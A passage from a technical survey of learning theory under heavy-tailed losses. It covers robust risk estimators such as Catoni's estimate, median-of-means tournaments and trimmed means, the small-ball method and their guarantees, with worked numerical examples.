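The annealed excess risk is never larger than the true excess risk, and it can be far smaller because rare, very large losses barely affect it. Suppose h has the same losses as h* except that it loses an extra $100 million in one case out of 100,000. Its excess risk is $1,000, but with η = 0.01 per dollar its annealed excess risk is a tenth of a cent.

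The witness condition rules out such cases. It requires constants u and c > 0 such that, for every predictor in the class,

E[L·1(L ≤ u)] ≥ c·E[L]

A fixed share of each predictor's excess risk must come from excess losses that are not too large, so that a sample has a fair chance of showing that the predictor is worse. The constant in the final bound grows with u, so the result does not cover a class in which rare losses can be arbitrarily large.

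The Bernstein condition with β = 1 implies the witness condition, because excess losses above 2B contribute at most E[L²]/(2B), which is at most r/2. The regression example therefore satisfies the witness condition even with heavy-tailed noise, and with Gaussian noise it satisfies all three conditions. For bounded losses, *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds* (2022) notes that the Bernstein condition with β = 1 is equivalent to the central and witness conditions together.

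When heavy-tailed noise violates the central condition, Grünwald and Mehta can use a weaker condition, v-PPC. It limits how much an idealized predictor, built from mixtures of the class, can improve on h*. v-PPC allows power-law tails, and the rate lies between 1/√n and 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, depending on how strongly the condition holds.

### Learning with only a p-th moment

Without a Bernstein-type condition, learners face the same slow exponent as in estimating one average. Fang and colleagues choose the predictor with the lowest Catoni-type estimate instead of the lowest sample average. For a class of N predictors, the excess risk is at most a constant times

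(ln(2N/δ)/n)^((p−1)/p)

Suppose that E|ℓ − R|^1.5 is at most 1,000 for each of N = 1,000 predictors. With n = 10,000 cases and δ = 0.001, the excess risk is at most about $66. For infinite classes, a measure of how many predictors it takes to approximate the whole class replaces ln N. If that measure is finite, the exponent of n stays the same.

Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, obtain the same exponent by averaging exp(−gℓ) for a small g > 0 and converting the result back with −ln(average)/g. Every term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so Bernstein's inequality applies. The transformation biases the estimate of the expected loss downward by at most gᵖ⁻¹·mₚ, and choosing g proportional to n^(−1/p) balances this bias against the random error.

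Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, study the plain average and measure how strongly the chosen predictor depends on the sample. The expected gap between its true and sample average loss is at most

2^(1/p) · M · V · n^(−(p−1)/p)

in absolute value. Here M is the p-th root of the largest E|ℓ − R|ᵖ in the class, and V measures how much the probability of choosing each predictor varies from sample to sample. V is zero if the algorithm ignores the data.

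The rate in n holds only if V does not grow with n, and V can be large. If an algorithm uses the data to pick one of 1,000 predictors deterministically, and each is equally likely to be picked, V is about 100 at p = 1.5. With M = $100 and 10,000 cases, the bound is about $740. With N equally likely predictors, V grows like N^(1/p), compared with a power of ln N for Fang and colleagues. This growth is partly a real weakness of the plain average, because the largest error among N independent averages of heavy-tailed losses can grow at the same rate.

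### Expected error and high probability

The learning results differ in the kind of promise they make.

| Result | Rate | Holds in expectation | Holds with probability 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinh and colleagues | Up to n^(−1/(2−γ)) | Not stated | Yes, but the bound grows like a power of 1/δ |
| Grünwald and Mehta, central and witness | 1/n, up to logarithms | Yes | Yes |
| Grünwald and Mehta, v-PPC and witness | Between 1/√n and 1/n | Yes | No |
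| Fang and colleagues | n^(−(p−1)/p) | Not stated | Yes |
| Aminian and colleagues, finite class | n^(−(p−1)/p) | Not stated | Yes |
| Aminian and colleagues, information-theoretic | n^(−(p−1)/p) | Yes | No |
| Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues | n^(−(p−1)/p) if V is bounded | Yes | No |

A bound on an expected value is of limited use to an evaluator who must keep the failure probability at 0.001. Excess risk is never negative, so if its expected value is at most $1, Markov's inequality implies that it is at most $1,000 with probability at least 0.999. This conversion fails for the bound of Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues, because the gap between true and sample average loss can be positive or negative. The expected gap can be close to zero while individual samples give large gaps in both directions.

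## Choosing a predictor when the training losses are heavy-tailed

Choosing a predictor requires more than a good estimator of a single predictor's average loss. As with the plain average, the estimates must be accurate for every predictor in the class at once, and there must be a way to find the predictor with the lowest estimate.

### What extreme losses do to ERM

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 candidate systems on the same 10,000 episodes and deploys the one with the lowest sample average loss. Each system's mean squared loss is at most 10,000, as in the running example. Let ĥ be the chosen system and h* the best one. Then

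R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + a ≤ R̂(h*) + a ≤ R(h*) + a + b

where a limits how far any system's sample average can fall below its true average, and b limits how far the sample average of h* can rise above its true average. With δ = 0.001 split equally between the two, the one-sided bound for non-negative losses gives a = $5.40, even though it covers all 1,000 systems. Chebyshev's inequality gives b = $44.70 for h* alone. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a is only $6.50 but b is about $1,410.

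A single extreme loss can make ERM reject the best system. A loss of $316,000 adds $31.60 to that system's average, and ERM may then choose a system that is almost $32 worse. Even then, the evaluator's upper limit on the chosen system's true average, R̂(ĥ) + $5.40, is still valid.

In regression, one extreme case can also pull the choice towards a particular wrong predictor. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x plus noise that is nearly always zero but occasionally very large in either direction. The sample has nine cases in three blocks, each with x = 1, 2 and 3. Eight cases have no noise, and one with x = 3 has noise of +70, so its y is 76 instead of 6.

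Least squares, which is ERM with squared error, chooses a slope of 7. Compared with a slope of 2, this raises the total squared loss on the eight clean cases by 825 but lowers the loss on the extreme case by 1,875. For new cases with the same three values of x, the true average loss is about 117 higher with slope 7 than with slope 2. The table compares the two slopes by the sample average and three robust estimates.

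| Estimate of the average squared loss | Slope 2 | Slope 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 544 | 428 |
| Catoni's estimate, with 1/α = 100 | 96 | 191 |
| Median of the three block averages | 0 | 117 |
| Average without the largest and smallest loss | 0 | 114 |

All three robust estimates rank slope 2 first.

The same thing happens with many inputs. *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2016) studies linear regression with d uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and independent noise ξ with standard deviation s. The distance between the least squares coefficients and the true ones is roughly the length of the vector (1/n)·Σξᵢxᵢ. Its mean squared length is s²d/n, so the typical error is about s√(d/n). If we assume only that the noise has finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality limits the error to about s√(d/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With d =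 20, s = 10 and n = 10,000, the typical error is 0.45, but the limit at δ = 0.001 is 14.

Lugosi and Mendelson report that the weakness of empirical risk minimization (ERM) under heavy tails is real and does not come from a loose proof. ERM does well when the inputs and targets are sub-Gaussian, but with heavy tails it achieves an error of order s√(d/n) only on samples that contain almost no misleading cases.

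### Minimizing Catoni's estimate of the risk

The most direct remedy is to replace the sample average in ERM. In *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses*, Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2014) compute Catoni's estimate of each predictor's mean loss, using the same scale α for all predictors, and choose the predictor with the lowest estimate. The learner has to know an upper bound v on the variance of every predictor's loss.

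For a class of N predictors, adding up the failure probabilities shows that the excess risk is at most about

2·√(2v·ln(2N/δ)/n)

With the 1,000 systems above, this limit is $10.80 at δ = 0.001 and $13.10 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The limits for ERM are about $50 and $1,420.

An infinite class needs a measure of its size. With the scale chosen for δ and a large enough sample, Brownlees and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 3δ the excess risk is at most

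12·√(2v·ln(1/δ)/n) + L·ln(2/δ)·(γ₂/√n + γ₁/n)

Here L is a universal constant. Both γ₂ and γ₁ add up, over all levels of precision, how many predictors it takes to approximate the class. For γ₂, the distance between two predictors is the root mean square difference between their losses, and for γ₁ it is the largest difference on any possible case. In the running example, the first term alone is about $48, so the theorem is more useful for its rate than for a margin in dollars.

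γ₁ can be finite even when the losses are unbounded. If predictions are bounded and the loss is absolute error, two predictors' losses never differ by more than their predictions do, however extreme the target is. The learner then needs only a known limit on the target's mean square. With squared error, the difference between two losses grows with the target, so γ₁ is infinite. Brownlees and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which uses distances measured on the sample and requires a known limit on the target's fourth moment. Part of the bound grows like a power of 1/δ, but that part shrinks quickly as n increases.

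They also apply the method to k-means clustering, with unsquared distance as the loss. The excess risk falls like 1/√n if the observations have a finite second moment, but the learner must know upper bounds on the variance and on the distance of the best centres from the origin. For ordinary k-means with p finite moments, Telgarsky and Dasgupta earlier obtained the rate n^(−1/2+2/p), which is only n^(−1/4) for p = 8.

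The main practical difficulty is optimization. Catoni's influence function flattens for large losses, so the estimated risk is generally not convex in the predictor's parameters, even if the loss is. A search for the minimum can then stop at a solution that is only locally best.

Brownlees and colleagues tested the method on simulated regression and clustering data. The regression had five Gaussian inputs with correlations of 0.9 and noise with a Pareto tail. The clustering data came from four groups of points in the plane, also with Pareto tails. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of tail index and sample size, with sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. The table shows the ordinary method's excess risk as a multiple of the Catoni version's, for samples of 500.

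| Tail index | Regression | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 3.01 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 4.01 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The Catoni version was no worse at any sample size, and the ratio for regression was about 40 with 50 cases and a tail index of 2.01. But both experiments used squared losses, whose variance is finite only when the tail index is above 4. The largest gains therefore came in settings the theorems do not cover, and the gains were modest where the theorems apply.

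### A generalized median of separate fits

Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, leave the training procedure as it is and repeat it on separate parts of the data:

1. Divide the sample at random into k groups, where k is 18·ln(1/δ) with the logarithm rounded up.
2. Run ERM on each group, which gives k candidate predictors.
3. For each candidate, find the smallest radius within which more than half of all the candidates lie.
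4. Choose the candidate with the smallest radius.

In the example with nine cases, the three blocks give slopes of 2, 2 and 17, and the procedure chooses 2.

To see why this works in general, suppose that each group's candidate lies within ε of the best predictor with probability at least 2/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, more than half of the candidates are this close, except with probability at most exp(−k/18). Call these candidates good. Any two of them lie within 2ε of each other, so the smallest radius is at most 2ε. The ball around the chosen candidate also contains more than half of the candidates, so it contains a good one. The chosen candidate is therefore within 2ε of a good candidate, and so within 3ε of the best predictor.

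The groups must not overlap, because the argument needs independent candidates. Drawing them with replacement, as the bootstrap does, would break the proof.

The argument also needs a link between low loss on a group and closeness to the best predictor. Hsu and Sabato obtain it by assuming that the average loss on each group is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction around its minimum. To turn closeness back into low excess risk, they assume that the loss is smooth, so that it does not curve upward too sharply. Squared error meets both conditions if each group has enough cases. With d inputs, suitable limits on fourth moments and a sample size of at least a constant times d·ln(1/δ), the true average loss of the chosen predictor is at most

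(1 + C·d·ln(1/δ)/n)·R(h*)

for some constant C. The learner does not need to know the variance of the noise, only δ.

*ℓ₁-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) notes that earlier results for median-of-means methods covered only squared or strongly convex losses, so they did not apply to absolute error, which is not strongly convex.

The procedure is easy to run, because it consists of k ordinary fits and a table of distances between them, but the constants in its error bound are large. Estimating a single mean is a special case, with squared error as the loss. For σ = $100, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.001, the general theorem, with 126 groups, bounds the error at about $190, whereas the direct proof for median-of-means bounds it at $15.

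With heavy-tailed inputs, the distances between candidates must also be estimated from the data. The general theorem for estimated distances requires 5,184 groups of at least four cases each at δ = 0.001, so it does not cover a sample of 10,000. Hsu and Sabato confirmed improvements in some simulations, but say the large constants limit the practical gains to very small δ.

### Median-of-means tournaments

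Lugosi and Mendelson compare predictors directly instead of estimating each one's risk. Their method is for squared error and works as a tournament:

1. Use one part of the data to estimate the distance between every two predictors, and let two predictors play a match only if they are far enough apart.
2. Divide another part of the data into blocks. In each match, the predictor with the lower average loss on more than half of the blocks wins.
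3. Keep the predictors that win all their matches.
4. Hold a further round among these to select one with low excess risk.

In the nine-case example, slope 7 has the lower average loss on the block with the extreme case, but slope 2 has the lower average loss on the other two blocks, so it wins the match.

The proof only has to show that the best predictor h* beats every distant rival, which does not require an accurate estimate of any predictor's risk. If a rival's prediction differs from that of h* by D on one case, the rival's extra loss there is again D² − 2Dξ, without the large term ξ². Let r be the root mean square of D. On a block of m cases, D² typically averages around r² and 2Dξ around 2sr/√m. When r is well above s/√m, h* therefore has the lower loss on most blocks. Any rival that far away loses its match against h*, so every predictor that survives is close to h*.

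For linear regression, the tournament's error is at most a constant times s√(d/n), except with probability exponentially small in d. This requires only that the noise have finite variance and the inputs have slightly more than two moments. Even when δ is as small as e⁻ᵈ, the excess risk is still of order s²d/n, whereas Hsu and Sabato's bound gives s²d²/n. Lugosi and Mendelson prove guarantees of this kind for almost any convex class and show that they are the best possible up to constants. The results also apply to a non-convex class if the target is a member of the class plus symmetric, independent noise.

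However, nobody can run the tournament for most classes of interest, because it requires a match between every two predictors that are far enough apart, and even the linear predictors form an infinite class. Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, add that one must know in advance the error the learner is trying to achieve, since this determines which predictors are far enough apart.

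### Min-max median-of-means

Lecué and Lerasle replace the tournament with a single optimization problem. The best predictor h* has the property that no rival g has a lower true average loss, so it minimizes the largest value of R(h) − R(g) over all rivals g. Replacing the unknown difference with a median-of-means estimate gives the rule: choose the h that minimizes

max over g of MOM(ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(g, z))

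where MOM stands for the median of the block averages. As in the tournament, the noise that two predictors share cancels within each block before the median is taken.

Oliveira and Resende restate the resulting guarantee for squared error. For the linear regression above, and with enough cases, the distance from the best predictor is at most of the order of

s·(√(d/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) + √ε)

where ε is the fraction of records that an adversary may have altered after seeing the whole sample. The learner does not have to know s, but the number of blocks has to exceed a quantity that depends on the complexity of the class.

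The guarantee also limits ε, and the limit depends on the ratio of the root mean square difference between two predictors' outputs to their mean absolute difference. This ratio is large when the predictors differ on only a few cases. For Gaussian inputs it is about 1.25, and the published constants then allow at most eight altered records in 10,000.

To approximate the solution for large models, Lecué and Lerasle use block gradient descent. It starts with some h and a rival g and repeats the following steps:

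1. Divide the cases into blocks at random.
2. Compute the average loss difference between h and g on each block, and find the block with the median difference.
3. Change the parameters of h a little to lower its loss on that block, and do the same for g.

Blocks with extreme losses rarely have the median difference, so they rarely affect the parameters. Each round takes roughly as much computation as evaluating all the losses once and taking a gradient step on one block, so the method can handle large samples. But the guarantee above applies to the exact solution of the min-max problem, which the descent may not find because the objective is not convex in general.

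### Uniform trimmed means

Oliveira and Resende use trimming instead of blocks. For each predictor, they remove the k largest and k smallest losses and average the rest. If no records are altered and δ = 0.001, k is 8 for any sample size. If up to a fraction ε may be altered, k rises to about 1.5·εn.

Their theorem covers a whole class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's trimmed mean is within

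C·(8E + ν_q·(ln(3/δ)/n)^((q−1)/q) + ν_p·ε^((p−1)/p))

of its true average loss. Here E is the expected largest gap in the class between the plain and true averages, and ν_q is the largest value in the class of (E|ℓ − R|^q)^(1/q). The bound holds for any q between 1 and 2 and any p of at least 1, so it also covers losses with infinite variance. The learner needs to know δ and ε, but not the moments.

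The proof first shows that, with high probability, every predictor in the class has at most a few losses further than some distance M from its true average loss. Trimming that many losses at each end gives nearly the same result as clipping every deviation at M. The clipped deviations are bounded, so their averages are easy to control.

Trimming handles altered records better than median-of-means does. If a fraction ε of the records is altered, median-of-means bounds include an added error of order σ√ε, however many moments the loss has. For trimmed means, the added error is of order ν₄·ε^(3/4) if the fourth moment is finite. When 1% of records are altered, these terms are 10% of σ for median-of-means and about 3.2% of ν₄ for trimmed means. No method can improve on the trimmed mean's dependence on ε by more than a constant factor.

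The constant C is 768 for ε between 0 and 1/4. With σ = $100 and 10,000 cases, the second term alone is about $2,170, so the theorem gives no usable margin for the running example.

For regression, Oliveira and Resende use the same min-max rule as Lecué and Lerasle but replace the median with a trimmed mean of the loss differences. The error terms for sample size and δ keep the same form, and the term for altered records improves as described. With Gaussian inputs and δ = 0.001, the published constants allow 41 altered records in 10,000 instead of eight.

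They state that nobody can compute this estimator efficiently, so their experiments use a heuristic that alternates between improving the predictor and improving its rival. They compared this heuristic with least squares and with the median-of-means method of Lecué and Lerasle. In one set of simulations, the inputs were Gaussian, the noise was Gaussian or t-distributed with 1, 2 or 4 degrees of freedom, and they replaced the target with 10,000 in a fraction of cases.

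Least squares did badly whenever the data included altered cases or heavy-tailed noise. The trimmed method tended to beat median-of-means in moderately large samples and at intermediate levels of contamination, while median-of-means was better at very low and very high levels. Median-of-means had an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters gave it the number of blocks that produced the lowest prediction error, which a real learner would not know. The theorem does not cover the simulations whose noise had 1 or 2 degrees of freedom, because such noise has infinite variance.

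### What each method requires

| Method | Must know a variance limit | Must know δ | Tolerates altered records | Computable at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | No | No | Yes, if the loss is convex |
| Catoni's estimate | Yes | Only for the best bound | Not covered by the theorem | Approximately |
| Generalized median | No | Yes | Not covered by the theorem | Yes |
| Tournament | No, but must know the target error | Yes | Yes, if most blocks are clean | No |
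| Min-max median-of-means | No | Yes | Yes, with error of order √ε | Approximately |
| Min-max trimmed mean | No | Yes, and also ε | Yes, with the best possible rate | Approximately |

For a short list of finished systems, the evaluator can compute Catoni's estimate for each one exactly, which avoids the optimization problem. If the evaluator can also justify a limit on the variance, that limit gives a margin in dollars. For training a linear model with squared error, the generalized median is the only robust method here with a proof that covers the procedure people run. For larger models, the available procedures are heuristics that resemble a method with a guarantee.

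### How failure shows

A learner can detect a non-convex objective by starting the same method from different parameters and checking whether it ends at clearly different predictors. If it does, the learner can keep the solution with the lowest robust objective value, but cannot be sure that it is the overall minimum. The excess-risk bounds do not apply to a solution that is far from the minimum.

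If there are too few blocks, altered records can distort the median. If 100 of 10,000 records are false, they can fall into 100 different blocks, so the learner needs more than 200 blocks to be sure that most contain none. Each block then has fewer than 50 records, which may be too few to fit a model with many inputs. If the chosen predictor changes a lot when the learner divides the data differently, that is a warning sign.

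For someone worried about large losses, the most serious failure is that the median can fail to reflect a rare group of cases. Suppose system A loses $2 in every episode, and system B loses $3,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing otherwise. B's mean squared loss is 9,000, so B satisfies the assumption of the running example. A is the better system because B's true average loss is $3. The table shows how often each method chooses A after 10,000 episodes.

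| Method | Chance of choosing the better system |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 87% |
| Catoni's estimate, with 1/α = $2,570 | 78% |
| Trimmed mean, with 8 losses removed at each end | 8% |
| Median-of-means, with 56 blocks | Less than one in a million |

About 84% of the blocks contain no $3,000 loss, so B appears to have no losses on most of them and is chosen. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the two averages differ by only $1, which is smaller than all the proven margins. But the error always favors the system with the rare large losses.

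Oliveira and Resende observed a similar effect in a second set of simulations, where 70% of the inputs were zero and they altered informative records by setting their inputs to zero too. Least squares was no longer worse than the robust methods in most cases. They suggest that the robust methods treat the remaining non-zero inputs as outliers, while least squares in effect ignores the zeros.

If the rare cases belong to a known group, such as one type of road or one category of customer, the learner can compute the average loss for that group separately and weight it by the group's known frequency. Otherwise, it helps to compare the robust method's choice of predictor with ERM's. If they differ, the learner should check whether the few cases responsible are recording errors or real losses.

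The chosen predictor's true average loss can also be higher than its robust estimate from the training data. To get an upper limit, the evaluator can choose a system using half of the 10,000 episodes and apply the one-sided bound for the plain average to the other half. With 5,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, the margin is $5.26. The bound holds however the evaluator chose the system, provided that the system's mean squared loss is at most 10,000.

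## The small-ball method: learning without concentration

ERM with squared error can find a good predictor even when heavy tails make sample averages of the losses unreliable. Mendelson proved this in *Learning without Concentration* (2014) for convex classes, which contain every weighted average of their members.

Let h* again be the best predictor in the class and ξ = y − h*(x) the noise. For another predictor h, let D = h(x) − h*(x) be the difference between the two predictions on one case. The root mean square of D, written r, serves as the distance between h and h*. As in the earlier regression example, the excess loss of h on one case is

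L = D² − 2Dξ

To rule h out, it is enough to show that the sample average of L is positive, meaning that the average of D² exceeds twice the average of Dξ. This requires only a lower bound on the average of D², and a heavy upper tail doesn't interfere with a lower bound.

### Upper and lower bounds on the same average

Mendelson gives an example that depends on the sample size. For samples of 10,000 cases, D is 200 or −200 in one case out of 100 million, and otherwise 1 or −1. The true average of D² is 1.0004. About one sample in 10,000 contains a difference of 200 or −200, which raises that sample's average of D² to about 5. An upper bound close to the true value therefore fails too often if δ is one in a million. But the sample average of D² is never below 1.

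The small-ball condition extends this to differences that can be close to zero. It requires constants κ and q, both above zero, such that for every two predictors in the class

P(|D| ≥ κr) ≥ q

where D is now the difference between those two predictors and r is its root mean square. The condition limits how often a difference can be very small compared with its typical size. It puts no limit on how large a difference can be, and D need not have any finite moment above the second.

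For one pair of predictors, the lower bound follows by counting. Each case either has |D| ≥ κr or does not, so the number of such cases has a binomial distribution with a mean of at least qn. It is below qn/2 with probability at most exp(−qn/8). Otherwise the sample average of D² is at least

(q/2)·κ²·r²

If D is Gaussian with mean zero, |D| is at least r/2 with probability 0.617, so the condition holds with κ = 1/2 and q = 0.617. With 10,000 cases, the probability that the sample average of D² falls below 7.7% of its expected value is then less than e⁻⁷⁷⁰.

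### From fourth moments to the small-ball condition

The Paley–Zygmund inequality derives the condition from a limit on the ratio of moments K = E[D⁴]/r⁴. Choose u between 0 and 1, and split the mean of D² into the part from cases with |D| below ur and the part from the rest. The first part is at most u²r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at most √(E[D⁴]·P(|D| ≥ ur)). Therefore

r² ≤ u²r² + √(K·r⁴·P(|D| ≥ ur))

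and solving for the probability gives

P(|D| ≥ ur) ≥ (1 − u²)²/K

The table compares this limit with the true probability for u = 1/2.

| Difference D | K | Paley–Zygmund limit | True probability that \|D\| ≥ r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 19% | 62% |
| t-distributed, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 6.3% | 55% |
| Mendelson's example for 10,000 cases | 17 | 3.3% | 100% |
| t-distributed, 3 degrees of freedom | infinite | none | 45% |
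| Fixed difference in 1 case out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.056% | 0.1% |

A finite fourth moment is not necessary, as the fourth row shows. Mendelson proves that it is enough to bound either the ratio of any one higher moment to the second moment or the ratio of the root mean square of D to its mean absolute value.

Suppose that the inputs to a linear predictor are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The difference between two linear predictors is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its ratio K is at most the larger of 3 and the largest ratio for a single input. If each input has a ratio of at most 9, the condition holds for every pair of linear predictors with κ = 1/2 and q = 0.0625, however many inputs there are.

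### Covering a whole class

The lower bound has to hold for all distant predictors at once on the same sample. Mendelson again counts the cases with large differences. Each case adds at most 1 to a count, so McDiarmid's inequality applies even though the differences are unbounded. He replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that rises from 0 at |D| = κr/2 to 1 at |D| = κr. A small change in D then changes the count only slightly, so he can bound the error of the counts in terms of the Rademacher complexity of the differences.

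The result holds for predictors that are at least a distance r_quad from h*. This first complexity parameter is the smallest r for which

E[max |(1/n)·Σεᵢ·D(xᵢ)|] ≤ (κq/32)·r

where the maximum is over all predictors within distance r of h*, and each εᵢ is a random sign. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−nq²/2), every predictor further away than r_quad differs from h* by at least κ/2 times its distance on at least qn/4 cases. Its average of D² is then at least κ²q/16 times its squared distance. Convexity matters here because it allows any distant predictor to be moved towards h* until it is exactly a distance r away, without leaving the class.

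The small-ball condition cannot replace a limit on the complexity of the class. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Restricted Eigenvalues Beyond Gaussian Width*, construct an example that we can state with 20,000 equally common types of case. For every way of dividing the types into two equal halves, the class has a predictor that agrees with h* on one half and differs from it on the other. Any sample of 10,000 cases contains at most 10,000 types, so some predictor agrees with h* on every observed case but is wrong on half of all types, even though each predictor differs noticeably from h* on at least a third of cases.

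Their example settles a question that Banerjee and colleagues posed in 2015. They had asked whether the small-ball condition would let heavy-tailed inputs succeed with about as many cases as Gaussian inputs need. Fu and colleagues show that it does not in general, even if the inputs are uncorrelated, have equal variances and have finite moments of every order. A sufficient sample size is instead of the order of

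(v·ln(2/q) + ln(1/δ))/q

where v is the VC dimension of the events "|D| is large". For linear predictors, v is proportional to the number of inputs.

### The theorem for ERM

The second complexity parameter, r_noise, measures how strongly the noise can make a wrong predictor look good. It is the smallest r for which, with probability at least 1 − δ/4,

max |(1/n)·Σεᵢ·ξᵢ·D(xᵢ)| ≤ γ·r²

where the maximum is again over predictors within distance r of h*, and γ is a small multiple of κ²q. Beyond this distance, the noise term in the excess loss is too small to cancel the average of D². Convexity also ensures that the expected value of −2Dξ is never negative, so it cannot favor h over h*. The sample average of L is therefore positive for every predictor that is further away than both parameters, and ERM cannot choose it. Mendelson's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2exp(−nq²/2),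 the distance between ERM's choice and h* is at most

2·max(r_noise, r_quad)

For linear regression with d uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the left-hand side in the definition of r_quad is at most r·√(d/n), so r_quad is zero once n is at least 1,024·d/(κq)². With Gaussian inputs and the best choice of κ, this is about 8,900 cases per input. A sample of 10,000 is therefore large enough for only one input, and the theorem is more useful for its rate than for a margin. In the same setting, if the noise is independent of the inputs and has standard deviation s, r_noise is of the order of s√(d/(nδ)), the same as the earlier limit from Chebyshev's inequality.

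When there is no noise, r_noise is zero and the error depends only on r_quad. The error can still be large if the class contains predictors that are far from h* but agree with it on every observed case. For any learning method, there is a target in the class that the method misses by at least a quarter of the largest distance between such predictors, with probability at least 1/2.

Separating the two parameters also improves the guarantees for bounded losses. Mendelson considers linear predictors with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most R, with bounded inputs and noise. In large samples, the older theorem bounds the squared distance by a multiple of R²d/n, even if there is hardly any noise. The new theorem bounds it by a multiple of s²d/n. With R = 10 and s = 0.1, the new bound is 10,000 times smaller, apart from constants.

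### Other convex losses

Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions*, extends the method to losses of the form φ(y − h(x)), where φ is convex. By Taylor's theorem, the excess loss on one case is

L = ½·φ″(z)·D² − φ′(ξ)·D

for some z between ξ and ξ − D. For squared error, φ″ is 2 and φ′(ξ) is 2ξ, which gives the earlier formula. If φ″ is above a positive constant everywhere, the same proof works. Otherwise, the count may include only cases where |D| is large and φ″(z) is not close to zero.

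The noise now enters through φ′(ξ) instead of ξ, which can limit the influence of large noise values. The Huber loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so φ′ is bounded. A very large noise value then has no more influence than one at the point where the loss becomes linear. However, φ″ is zero for large errors, so they add nothing to the quadratic term.

*On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* (2021) extends the method to dependent observations, for convex losses whose curvature near zero is at least a fixed positive amount.

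### Heavy-tailed noise still costs confidence

The lower bound on D² fails with exponentially small probability, but the noise term may not. Lecué and Mendelson (2014), in *Performance of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation*, study least squares over all linear combinations of d given functions. If the noise is independent of the inputs with standard deviation at most s, and the small-ball condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−q²n/4) the excess risk is at most

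(16/(qκ²))² · s²d/(nδ)

The d/n rate is the best possible, but the bound grows like 1/δ. ERM provably cannot avoid this growth if the noise is assumed only to have finite variance. Even with Gaussian inputs, some noise distributions make the excess risk at least of order s²d/(nδ) with probability of order δ.

The more recent *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-informed Statistical Learning via the Small-ball Method* (2025) also obtains a distance that grows like 1/√δ, which it attributes to assuming only a bounded second moment of the noise. Median-of-means tournaments restore the logarithmic dependence on δ by replacing ERM.

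If the noise may depend on the inputs, Lecué and Mendelson need stronger assumptions, namely that the noise has a finite fourth moment and that K is bounded for all differences in the class. The rate is again d/n, but the constant in their bound grows like K³.

### Differences confined to rare cases

The small-ball condition nearly fails when two predictors differ only in rare cases. If they differ in one case out of 100,000, q can be at most 0.00001. About 90% of samples of 10,000 cases then contain no difference, so the average of D² in those samples is zero. In Mendelson's theorem, 2exp(−nq²/2) falls to 0.001 only when n reaches about 150 billion, although 690,000 cases are enough to observe a difference with probability 0.999.

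Least squares can fail even when the data are bounded. Suppose that the target is always 0 and that the single input equals 1 with probability 1 in 100,000 and 0 otherwise. In about 90% of samples of size 10,000, the input is always 0, so every coefficient fits the data perfectly and least squares may return any of them. A coefficient of one million has a true average squared loss of 10 million. Lecué and Mendelson prove that such failures can occur at any sample size and with any probability below 1, even when the target and all the given functions lie between −1 and 1. They describe the small-ball condition as a robust form of identifiability, the requirement that different predictors can be distinguished using the data.

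### Saumard's criticism

*On optimality of empirical risk minimization in linear aggregation* (Saumard, 2016) shows that the constants also degrade for common function bases. A histogram predictor divides the range of an input into d equal bins and predicts one number in each. Two such predictors can differ in a single bin, so q is at most 1/d if the input is uniformly distributed. The factor 1/q² in Lecué and Mendelson's bound then turns the rate d/n into d³/n. With 100 bins, the bound is at least 10,000 times too large. Piecewise polynomials and compactly supported wavelets have the same problem, because they also include functions that are zero over most of the range.

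The problem also affects sine and cosine waves, which is more surprising because they are spread over the whole range. Adding enough of them can produce a single narrow peak, and Saumard uses such a peak to show that q is at most of order d^(−3/4). The bound is then no better than d^(5/2)/n, which for d = 100 is 1,000 times d/n. He also proves that q is at least of order 1/d, but leaves the exact exponent open.

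The weakness lies in the proof rather than in ERM, which attains the rate d/n for all these bases when the noise is bounded. Lecué and Mendelson had warned that structured inputs might need constants that depend on which predictors are compared. Saumard follows this suggestion for sine and cosine waves. If the target is smooth enough, he can restrict the argument to differences that satisfy the condition with fixed constants. This restores the d/n rate for independent noise with only a finite variance, as long as d grows more slowly than about n^(1/3). The bound still grows like 1/δ.

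### A weaker condition

*Extending the small-ball method* (Mendelson, 2017) replaces the small-ball condition with a stable lower bound. With high probability, the sample average of D² must stay above a fraction 1 − η of its true mean even after any ℓ cases are removed. This requirement ensures that the bound does not depend on a few huge differences. The fraction can be close to 1, whereas the small-ball method gives only a small constant.

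If |D| never exceeds M, the stable lower bound holds with ℓ proportional to n·r²/M². The bound therefore covers bounded classes whose members can differ only in arbitrarily rare cases, and the number of cases needed depends on the distance r. Mendelson uses the bound to study ERM under a Bernstein condition.

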